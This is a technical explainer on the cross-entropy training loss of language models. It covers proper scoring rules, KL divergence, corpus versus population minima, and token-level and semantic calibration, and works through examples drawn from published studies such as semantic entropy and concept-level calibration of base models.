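# The cross-entropy training loss of language models: what it rewards and what it does not

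## The loss, its minimum and the terms used to judge it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every item that could come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, the corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives higher probability to the items that actually came next. This first stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. All later training, such as fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, is called post-training.

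Pre-training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Statisticians have used the same formula since the 1950s, calling it the logarithmic score, to grade weather forecasters and others who state probabilities.

### From tokens to a loss

The items are tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around 100,000. For each token v in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit z(v). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

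Q(v | prefix) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(w), where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

Every probability is above zero and together they add up to 1. Q is the model distribution.

A model never computes the probability of a whole text directly. As Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, set out, it breaks that probability into a product by the chain rule:

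Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability a model gives a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. The sequence loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the token losses because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.09. The sequence loss is 0.693 + 1.609 + 0.105 = 2.408, and dividing by three gives a loss per token of 0.803. These losses are in nats because they use natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give losses in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

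Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, here about 2.23. A model with this perplexity is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 2.23 equally likely tokens.

During training, the prefix always comes from the real text. If the model gives most of its probability to a wrong third token, it still predicts the fourth from the correct first three. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training fast because the program can compute the loss at every position of a passage at once. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows how little code teacher forcing takes in nanoGPT, a compact public implementation, where the targets are the input tokens shifted by one place. When generating text, the model instead continues from its own earlier output, which matters for long passages and for planning.

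### The minimum

Suppose that one prefix recurs without end in a stream of text, and that token v follows it in a share P(v) of cases. P is the data distribution for that prefix. The expected loss of a model with distribution Q is

L = −Σ P(v) log Q(v)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(v) log P(v) splits it into two parts:

L = −Σ P(v) log P(v) + Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the average surprise of its continuations under P. It does not depend on Q, so training cannot change it. KL(P ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss that arises because the model's distribution Q differs from the text's distribution P. The divergence cannot be negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, and therefore −KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(Q/P) ≤ Σ P (Q/P − 1) ≤ 0. It is zero only when Q = P. The lowest possible expected loss is therefore the entropy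 of the text, and only the data distribution reaches it.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the same identity for distributions over whole strings, and *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves it for next-token prediction over sequences. By the chain rule, a model that matches the text's next-token distribution after every prefix also matches its distribution over whole sequences.

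A network may be unable to reach the minimum, because there may be no setting of its parameters that reproduces P exactly. The entropy of natural text is also unknown. A developer can use samples from P to estimate the sum of the two terms, but cannot tell from that sum alone how much of it is entropy. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same loss, calls the entropy term the irreducible loss.

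### One prefix, three models

After a certain prefix, 70% of texts continue with token A and 30% with token B. Three models differ in the probabilities they give A and B. The table lists each model's expected loss, Brier score and accuracy.

| Probability of A / B | Loss (nats) | Excess over entropy | Perplexity | Brier score | Accuracy of top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 | 1.84 | 0.420 | 70% |
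| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 2.15 | 0.500 | 70% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 4.01 | 0.588 | 70% |

The loss for the second row is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.074 + 0.691 = 0.765 nats. About 90% of it comes from the 30% of cases in which B follows. In the third row, those cases contribute 1.382 of the 1.389 nats.

All three models rank A first, so they have the same accuracy. Greedy choice, which always outputs the most probable token, would give A every time for all three. Sampling, which draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, would give B in 30%, 10% and 1% of cases, respectively. The sampling program can adjust these probabilities by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T = 0.5 raises the first model's probability for A from 0.7 to 0.845, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.604. As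 T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice.

The cross-entropy loss separates the three models because it is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define these rules using a forecaster who states a distribution and receives a penalty once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when forecasters state the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other distribution gives a higher expected penalty.

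With two possible outcomes, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a version of the proof. If the true probability of outcome A is a and the model gives it q, the expected loss is −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q, −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = a, and the second derivative is positive everywhere, so q = a is the only minimum.

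A simple change to the penalty can make it improper. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability given to the observed token, the expected penalty in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4q. This keeps falling as q rises, so the best forecast would give A a probability of 1.0. A model trained with this penalty would learn to put all its probability on the most common continuation, an incentive that the logarithmic penalty removes.

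The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, sums the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, and it also has its minimum at 0.7. Language modelling settled on the logarithmic score because a model can compute it for a whole text. Shao and colleagues cite an older theorem showing that, apart from rescaling and added constants, this is the only proper rule that is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of what was observed. The Brier score of a whole text would require the probability of every other text of the same length. Shao and colleagues avoided this by applying the Brier score token by token, and they report substantial gains in translation and summarisation from changing the loss alone.

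Two losses with the same minimum can still produce different models, because real models do not reach it. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences among language models trained to forecast real yes-or-no events under five proper rules. Training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training with the logarithmic score gave the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. The models differed more in the kind of errors they made than in overall accuracy.

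### What one training step changes

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: the program computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. At the level of the logits the calculation is short. If token y came next, the loss is −z(y) + log Σ exp z(w), and its derivative with respect to the logit of any token v is

∂L/∂z(v) = Q(v) − 1 if v = y, and Q(v) otherwise.

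The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, a vector with 1 at the observed token and 0 everywhere else. A descent step on the logits subtracts a multiple of this gradient, so it raises the observed token's logit in proportion to one minus its predicted probability and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's predicted probability.

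The 0.9/0.1 model shows how single training steps add up. When A follows, the gradient for A's logit is −0.1, so the step raises the logit slightly. When B follows, the gradient is +0.9, so the step lowers the logit much more. The average over the text is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2, so training on balance lowers A's logit, even though A is the more common continuation. The average gradient is always Q − P, here 0.9 − 0.7, and it is zero when the two distributions agree.

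In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrite the cross-entropy gradient in reinforcement learning terms. The observed token receives a reward of 1 divided by its current probability. Every other token receives zero, whether it is a near-synonym of the observed token or gibberish. The probabilities of these other tokens fall only because all the probabilities must sum to 1.

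### Missing text costs more than added text

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(P ‖ Q) averages log(P/Q) over the continuations that occur in the text, so the loss grows without limit if the model's probability for one of them goes to zero. For a continuation that never occurs, P is zero and the term disappears. Giving it probability raises the loss only because less is left for the continuations that do occur.

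Suppose a fourth model, given the same prefix, assigns probability 0.35 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.5 to C, a token that never follows. A and B are still in the right ratio, so its excess loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a total of 1.304. The 0.99/0.01 model has a loss of 1.389. Cross-entropy therefore ranks a model that outputs an impossible token half the time above one that outputs only real continuations but almost never produces B. The Brier score reverses the order, with 0.815 for the model that outputs C and 0.588 for the other.

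Textbooks call this direction, with the data first, forward KL, and describe it as mode-covering: a model that cannot fit everything spreads out to cover all of the data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, turn the description into an equation. Consider multiplying all of a model's logits by one common factor, which amounts to changing the temperature. At a minimum of the loss, a tiny change of this factor must leave the loss unchanged, so the average of Σ (Q − P) z over all prefixes is zero. Since log Q equals z minus a constant for each prefix, it follows that

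average entropy of the model = average loss = average entropy of the text + average KL divergence

A fully trained model whose loss exceeds the data's entropy is thus more uncertain than the data, on average, by exactly its excess loss. The 0.9/0.1 model violates the equation because its entropy is 0.325 and its loss is 0.765. It is not at a minimum, since raising its temperature to about 2.6 would lower its loss by turning it into the 0.7/0.3 model.

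Real training runs stop before full convergence, so the equation might not hold in practice. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, and found that entropy and loss matched closely across model sizes. They found the same in the Pythia family. They conclude that pre-trained models tend to put too much probability on text outside the data instead of being overconfident about likely tokens. The equation is about averages, so a model that satisfies it can still be overconfident after particular prefixes. It is also guaranteed only for the data a model last trained on. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models happened to satisfy it on the fine-tuning data as well, but after fine-tuning they no longer satisfied it on the pre-training text.

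### The minimum on a finite corpus

So far P has stood for the whole distribution from which text comes. The minimum over that distribution, reached when Q = P, is the population minimum. Training uses a finite corpus, which has a different minimum. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) gives the probability of token v after a prefix at this minimum as the number of times the prefix occurs followed by v, divided by the number of times the prefix occurs.

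The two minima are nearly the same for short, common prefixes but differ for long ones. Izzo notes that a string of 20 or more tokens is unlikely to occur more than once in a corpus, except inside a longer duplicate. The Pythia models read text in windows of 2,048 tokens, so at most about 1% of their training predictions start from a prefix of fewer than 20 tokens. Nearly every prefix in the corpus is followed by exactly one token, and a model that fitted the corpus perfectly would give that token probability 1.

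If the example's prefix occurs once in the corpus, followed by A, the corpus minimum gives A probability 1 and B probability 0. This makes the loss zero on the corpus but the expected loss infinite on new text, where B follows the prefix in 30% of cases. Propriety guarantees that the minimum is the true distribution only when the loss is averaged over the population. Anyone who claims that "the loss makes the model match the distribution of text" therefore also needs to explain why training does not end at the corpus minimum.

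Trained models do not reach this minimum, where their predictions would match the corpus counts exactly. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters to the counts in their training corpus, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The sample deliberately mixed rare and common strings of different lengths. The distance was below 0.006 for a fifth of the sample, mostly computer code and templates that recur many thousands of times. It was high for ordinary sentences that occur once or twice. For example, the corpus contains "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" only once, so the distribution based on counts has an entropy of zero. The 12-billion-parameter model had not memorised the sentence and spread its probability widely, with an entropy of 6.15 nats. Its distribution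 is surely closer to how English speakers would continue the phrase.

The models also matched the counts poorly when many different tokens could follow a prefix, even if the prefix occurred more than 10,000 times, often enough for the counts to be reliable. Among these frequent prefixes, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counts and the misfit was 0.81 for the largest model. Representing real uncertainty is evidently difficult even with plentiful data, though the misfit shrank for longer prefixes. The Pythia models are small by current standards, and the two largest had an error in their starting values.

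If nearly every long prefix has a single continuation, it is also unclear how training leads a model to treat similar prefixes alike. Shared continuations, the older explanation for why contexts with similar meanings get similar internal representations, are missing when each prefix has its own continuation. Under a theoretical result called neural collapse, training to zero loss with equally frequent one-hot targets even places the representations of inputs with different targets equally far apart, whatever the inputs have in common.

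Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (June 2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, investigated this with three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs has a unique identification number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the correct next token is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The loss treats "red circle" and "red square" as unrelated. The second language has simple sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb together determine the class of the object. The third has nested brackets in which a word's position in a tree determines the category of the last word. The researchers trained transformers of various widths and depths on each language for 10,000 passes through the data. At intervals they measured how similar the model's final-layer representations were for every pair of inputs, then correlated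 these similarities with two ideal patterns, one in which similarity reflects shared attributes and one in which it depends only on whether the labels are identical.

Early in training, by pass 30 in the first two languages and pass 200 in the third, inputs that shared a colour or word class lay close together. For some models in the first language, the correlation with the attribute pattern came close to 1. Later this structure faded and the label-only pattern grew. In the first language, larger models came closer to both patterns. In the third, the shift to the label-only pattern remained partial, and narrow networks retained more of the early structure. A much simpler model without attention or depth went through the same two phases, so the effect seems to come from gradient descent acting on inputs that share parts.

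The shared structure therefore appeared during training but was absent at the minimum training ended in. It is unclear how far this applies to real language models. They usually see most of their text about once, not 10,000 times, and Zhao and colleagues say that fresh data may change the result. Real training also includes the first few tokens of every passage, where prefixes do repeat with different continuations.

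### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tokens to which it assigns a probability of 70% come next. To show this on a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts predictions into bins by predicted probability, then plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the 0.9/0.1 model's predictions of A would lie below the diagonal, at a predicted probability of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.7.

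Expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number, the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it. For the predictions of A, the three models score 0, 0.2 and 0.29. The measure is convenient, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports Ferrer and Ramos's objections that it depends on an arbitrary choice of bins and is not a proper scoring rule. For example, a model might give 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.8 and, equally often, 0.8 where it is 0.6. If one bin covers 0.5 to 1, the errors cancel and the score is 0, but if each value has its own bin, the score is 0.2.

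A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have a higher loss than necessary. Suppose the next token is either A or B, and A always follows half of the prefixes and follows the other half 40% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 after every prefix is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.611 nats. A model that gives A a probability of 1 after the first kind of prefix and 0.4 after the second is equally well calibrated, but its loss is only 0.337 nats. A proper scoring rule reflects this difference because its expected value splits into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts separate different cases.

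At the population minimum, a model is calibrated over tokens because Q equals P after every prefix. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds that the training data must be representative of the task on which the model is judged. The corpus minimum does not guarantee calibration on new text. A model that has memorised its corpus gives probability 1 to each next token there and is always right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that text. On new text, it would still give A probability 1 but be right in only 70% of cases. Even a model with calibrated token probabilities may not be calibrated over whole answers, because many different strings of tokens can express the same answer.

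### The symbols in the formula

The expected loss, −Σ P(v) log Q(v), depends only on how often each token v follows a prefix, P(v), and the probability the model assigns to it, Q(v). It has no term for truth, so facts affect the loss only through their effect on what people write. If a true sentence and a false one occur equally often in the same place, the best model gives them equal probability. The loss has no term for meaning either. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) states that cross-entropy "has no notion of the underlying geometry of the state space", which means that it doesn't measure how close one token is to another. Randomly renumbering the whole vocabulary in both the corpus and the model would leave every value of the loss unchanged.

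## Question answering with base models: from token probabilities to the meaning of answers

Because the loss does not depend on meaning, calibration over tokens carries over directly to answers only when the whole answer is one token. Researchers first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which have this form.

### Multiple choice

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four base models built at Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question, listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers treated the probabilities the model gave to the letters as its forecast. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests; MMLU, a set of exam questions; and three smaller sets that included logic puzzles and questions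 designed to make models answer incorrectly.

The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt began with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no clear link between accuracy and calibration, so a model could do badly on a task and still give probabilities that matched how often it was right.

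These results depended on the format. The model had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of one answer. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not eliminate the bias. Ranking the listed options is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

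A model can judge a longer answer with a single token if it is asked whether the answer is true or false. The researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of "true", which they called P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and it separated right answers from wrong ones even better when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had produced. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general.

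Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They drew 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the training target. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it cannot, where 0.5 is chance. After training on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage, where its calibration was very poor. So a model can learn to predict something about its answers before it writes them, at least on familiar kinds of question. The explanation of calibration over meanings, below, depends on this ability.

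### One answer, many strings

Suppose someone asks a base model for the capital of France, and it gives "Rome" a probability of 0.35, "Paris" 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25 and "London" 0.10. The mode, or most probable string, is "Rome", which is wrong. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" express the same answer, so they belong to one semantic class with a probability of 0.55, which makes the correct answer the most probable meaning.

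Choosing the single most probable answer string always gives "Rome". Sampling one answer at random gives Paris 55% of the time, and sampling many answers and counting them by meaning almost always identifies Paris as the model's answer.

The loss does not distinguish between probability split among phrasings of the same answer and probability split among different answers. If the reference text reads "It's Paris" and the model gives that text a probability of 0.25, the sequence loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats. The loss would be the same if the model had put the 0.30 it gave to "Paris" on "Berlin" instead.

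In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem after surface forms, the different wordings that split the probability of one idea. They studied multiple-choice tests in which each option is scored by the probability of its full text instead of its letter. One question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because it is a rare phrase, so "Puddle" can get the highest score. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, rates "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but rates "Canada" higher if the right option is written "U.S. of A.".

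Their correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.001 after the question and 0.0001 after the stub, while "Puddle" has 0.002 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score because it is ten times as likely after the question as after the stub, while "Puddle" is only twice as likely. Holtzman and colleagues compared this ratio with the plain probability and with the average log-probability per token, which was the common choice at the time. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, without solved examples, on five of their datasets.

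| Dataset | Plain probability | Average per token | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The ratio was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets for this model, and on a larger share for most smaller models. It can also lower accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that correct options in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, and the ratio discards their high probability. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are machine-written and often odd even without the context, so an ending's own probability helps identify the right answer, and the ratio removes that information.

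The gains alone don't prove that competition between wordings was the cause. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions, so that the options came first and the model scored the same sentence after each one, which left no wordings to compete. All the scoring methods necessarily agree on the reversed questions, because they differ only in how they treat different strings. A more informative test is whether plain probability is more accurate on the reversed questions than on the originals. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversal also makes some sentences less natural, which may hide a benefit, but the experiment supports the competition explanation less firmly than the paper's conclusion suggests.

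*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition cannot change which option is chosen. If all the strings outside the listed options together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, adding all of it to the runner-up would not change the choice. In the example with "Rome" and "Paris" as the options, the gap is 0.05 and the other strings have 0.35, so competition can decide the result, and it does. If one option had 0.80 and the other 0.15, competition could not change the choice, because the gap would be 0.65 and the other strings would have at most 0.05.

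### Training on groups of words

Several groups have proposed changing the training instead of the scoring. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, argue that the token loss treats "mom" as an error when the text has "mother", and that this biases models towards wording over meaning. *Conceptizer* (2026) gives an example in which a base model assigns "safety" and "protection" 32% each and the text continues with "safety". The training step then lowers the probability of "protection" just as it would for a wrong word. The paper proposes an extra loss over 9,061 groups of words that can replace each other in context.

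This describes a single training step correctly, but over many steps the changes cancel once the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "protection" follows such prefixes in 32% of cases, its probability stays at 32%. The token loss therefore keeps each synonym at its frequency in the text instead of driving it out, but under this loss, what the model learns about one synonym transfers slowly to the others.

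*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) trained models to predict sets of equivalent tokens. It reports closer agreement with human judgements of similarity and better results in classification and clustering, with a minimal rise in overall perplexity. Some rise is unsurprising, because the ordinary loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the individual tokens. A method that only moved probability between phrasings of the same answer would not change calibration over answers, because each answer's total probability would stay the same.

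### Semantic entropy

Competing wordings also distort measures of uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compare two models asked for the capital of France. One gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The other gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Both distributions over strings have an entropy of 0.94 nats, though the second model puts a total probability of 0.9 on Paris. Kuhn and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. This semantic entropy is still 0.94 for the first model but 0.33 for the second. In the earlier example, where "Rome" ranked first, grouping lowers the entropy from 1.31 to 0.93.

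Nobody can list every phrasing of an answer, so the method samples about ten answers to a question. It then groups them with a much smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go in the same class if each follows from the other, given the question. The question is needed because a single word such as "Paris" is not a complete claim without it. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, this grouping was right for 92.7% of cases in TriviaQA and 95.5% in CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

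Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy predicts errors in OPT, a family of open base models. For the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than ordinary entropy. On TriviaQA, the model's ten attempts at a question had on average 1.89 different meanings for questions it got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on that dataset.

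In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method to detect what they call confabulations, false answers that are also arbitrary. If a model instead gives the same false answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero and the method does not detect the hallucination.

AUROC measures ranking, not calibration, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues chose it because measuring calibration would require the total probability of every phrasing of the correct answer, which they considered infeasible for free text. Counting samples can estimate this total. If 28 of 50 sampled answers mean Paris, the probability of that meaning is about 0.56, however many phrasings it has.

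### Calibration over classes of answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple used such counts to ask whether base models are calibrated over meanings, and proposed an explanation of why they might be.

They start with a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and an answer string z and returns a class B(x, z). For the capital of France, B would map "Paris" and "It's Paris" to one class and "Rome" to another. The probability of class k is the sum over its strings:

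π(k | x) = Σ Q(z | x), over all strings z with B(x, z) = k

The semantic confidence is the probability of the most probable class, 0.55 in the example. The model's answer counts as correct if this class contains the reference answer. A model is B-confidence-calibrated, or B-calibrated for short, if its answers are correct for 70% of the questions on which its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

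The definition applies to any function B, including one that sorts answers by their first letter. A model can be calibrated for one B and not for another, so the theory has to explain for which B a model will be calibrated.

### Why a low loss implies calibration

Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on a group of questions, but its top class is right on only 60% of them. We could improve the model by lowering the probability of every string in the top class whenever the confidence is 70%, and scaling up the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. They call the second property local loss optimality. It is local because it concerns only a limited set of adjustments, so a model can have it and still be far from the best possible one.

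The core of the proof is short. Take all questions with confidence c, and let a be the share on which the top class is right. Multiply the probability of every string in the top class by eᵗ, then divide all probabilities by their new sum, 1 − c + c eᵗ. If the reference answer is in the top class, its log-probability rises by t and falls by the logarithm of that sum. Otherwise it only falls. The average change in loss is

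D(t) = ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t

At t = 0, the slope of this curve is c − a, the confidence minus the accuracy. A small negative t therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive t lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. The curve is convex, so when c = a, no value of t lowers the loss. In the full theorem, t can vary with the confidence level and take any value between −1 and 1.

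With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best adjustment is t = −0.44, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per answer. Correcting a gap of one percentage point, with c = 0.70 and a = 0.69, would lower it by only about 0.0002 nats. The loss therefore gives a clear incentive to remove large calibration errors but very little to remove small ones.

The argument resembles the one that links a trained model's entropy to its loss, except that it reweights one class instead of changing the temperature. In their appendix, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to other proper losses and to models that are only nearly optimal.

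### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem holds for any model and any B, but it does not show whether training produces a model that no such adjustment can improve. That depends on whether a network that predicts one token at a time can make the adjustment.

Suppose the model in the example should lower the probability of the answer Paris from 0.55 to 0.45. If each word is a token, it has to multiply the probabilities of the first tokens "Paris" and "It's" by 0.67, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. "Paris" goes from 0.30 to 0.25, "It's" from 0.25 to 0.20, "Rome" from 0.35 to 0.43 and "London" from 0.10 to 0.12. Lowering "Paris" is straightforward, but to lower "It's" by the right amount, the network must already represent that an answer beginning this way will end in Paris.

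Nakkiran and colleagues derive the general rule. The new probability of a token v is proportional to

Q(v | x, prefix) × [1 + (eᵗ − 1) g(v)]

where g(v) is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if v comes next. A network that can compute g at every step needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. It does not need to know the correct answer, only which answer it is itself likely to give and with what probability.

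A model can plausibly predict its answer to "What is the capital of France?" before it writes the first token. But for a word problem that takes ten lines of arithmetic, it may have no way of predicting its final number until it has written most of those lines.

The theory thus predicts that a base model will be calibrated over classes whose probabilities it can predict from the question alone. Only some of the steps leading to this prediction have been proved.

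| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is B-calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its top class lowers its loss | Proved |
| If the model can predict the class of its own answer at every step, a small added circuit can do the reweighting | Proved |
| If a small circuit can do the reweighting, training can easily find it | Conjectured |
| Training a base model leaves no easily found improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement |
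| A base model that can predict its answer classes from the question alone is B-calibrated | Conjectured from the steps above and tested by experiment |

The assumption about training also helps explain why the corpus minimum does no harm here. The relevant loss is the loss on new text, and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch it and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often keep training, because accuracy can still improve while the loss on new images gets worse. This may be why some image classifiers are severely overconfident while the base models in the study were not.

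### The experiments

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They tested both base models and instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training to follow requests. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (deliberately difficult factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics problems).

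Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or number, a full sentence, or, for the mathematics datasets only, written reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought). For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at temperature 1. In mathematics, a program extracted the final number from short answers and from reasoning. For full sentences, a separate language model extracted the core answer, and for factual questions it also judged which answers agreed. The researchers took the largest group of matching answers as the model's answer and the group's frequency as the semantic confidence. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which avoids hard boundaries between bins.

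Nearly all base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on lettered questions improved with size, but the two results are compatible because handling lettered options is a separate skill. The theory for open answers requires only that a model can predict how it will answer. Calibration held even for full-sentence answers, which were a harder test because the researchers varied the phrasing of the examples to encourage different wordings.

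Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from training that minimises something other than a proper loss, though it does not predict that post-training must cause miscalibration. Reward-based training tends to concentrate probability on the outputs that score best. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen miscalibration in a model trained by reinforcement learning, and found that sampling at a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of it on three tests.

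A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of answer style. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss. The third had then also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and favours the one that people or another model preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Learning to follow instructions was therefore not enough to destroy calibration here, and the miscalibration appeared with DPO, whose loss is not a proper scoring rule. The comparison covers only one model family at one size, so it cannot show that DPO always has this effect or that fine-tuning never does.

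Base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. This happens because the model's answer is chosen by plurality vote. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning end in the correct number, 72, and the other 20 make different mistakes and end in different numbers. The plurality answer is 72, with a semantic confidence of 60%. If every question in the dataset looks like this, the plurality answer is always right, so 60% confidence goes with 100% accuracy. A user who drew only one chain would be right 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern in GSM8K, where the plurality answer was almost always right but often had a weak plurality.

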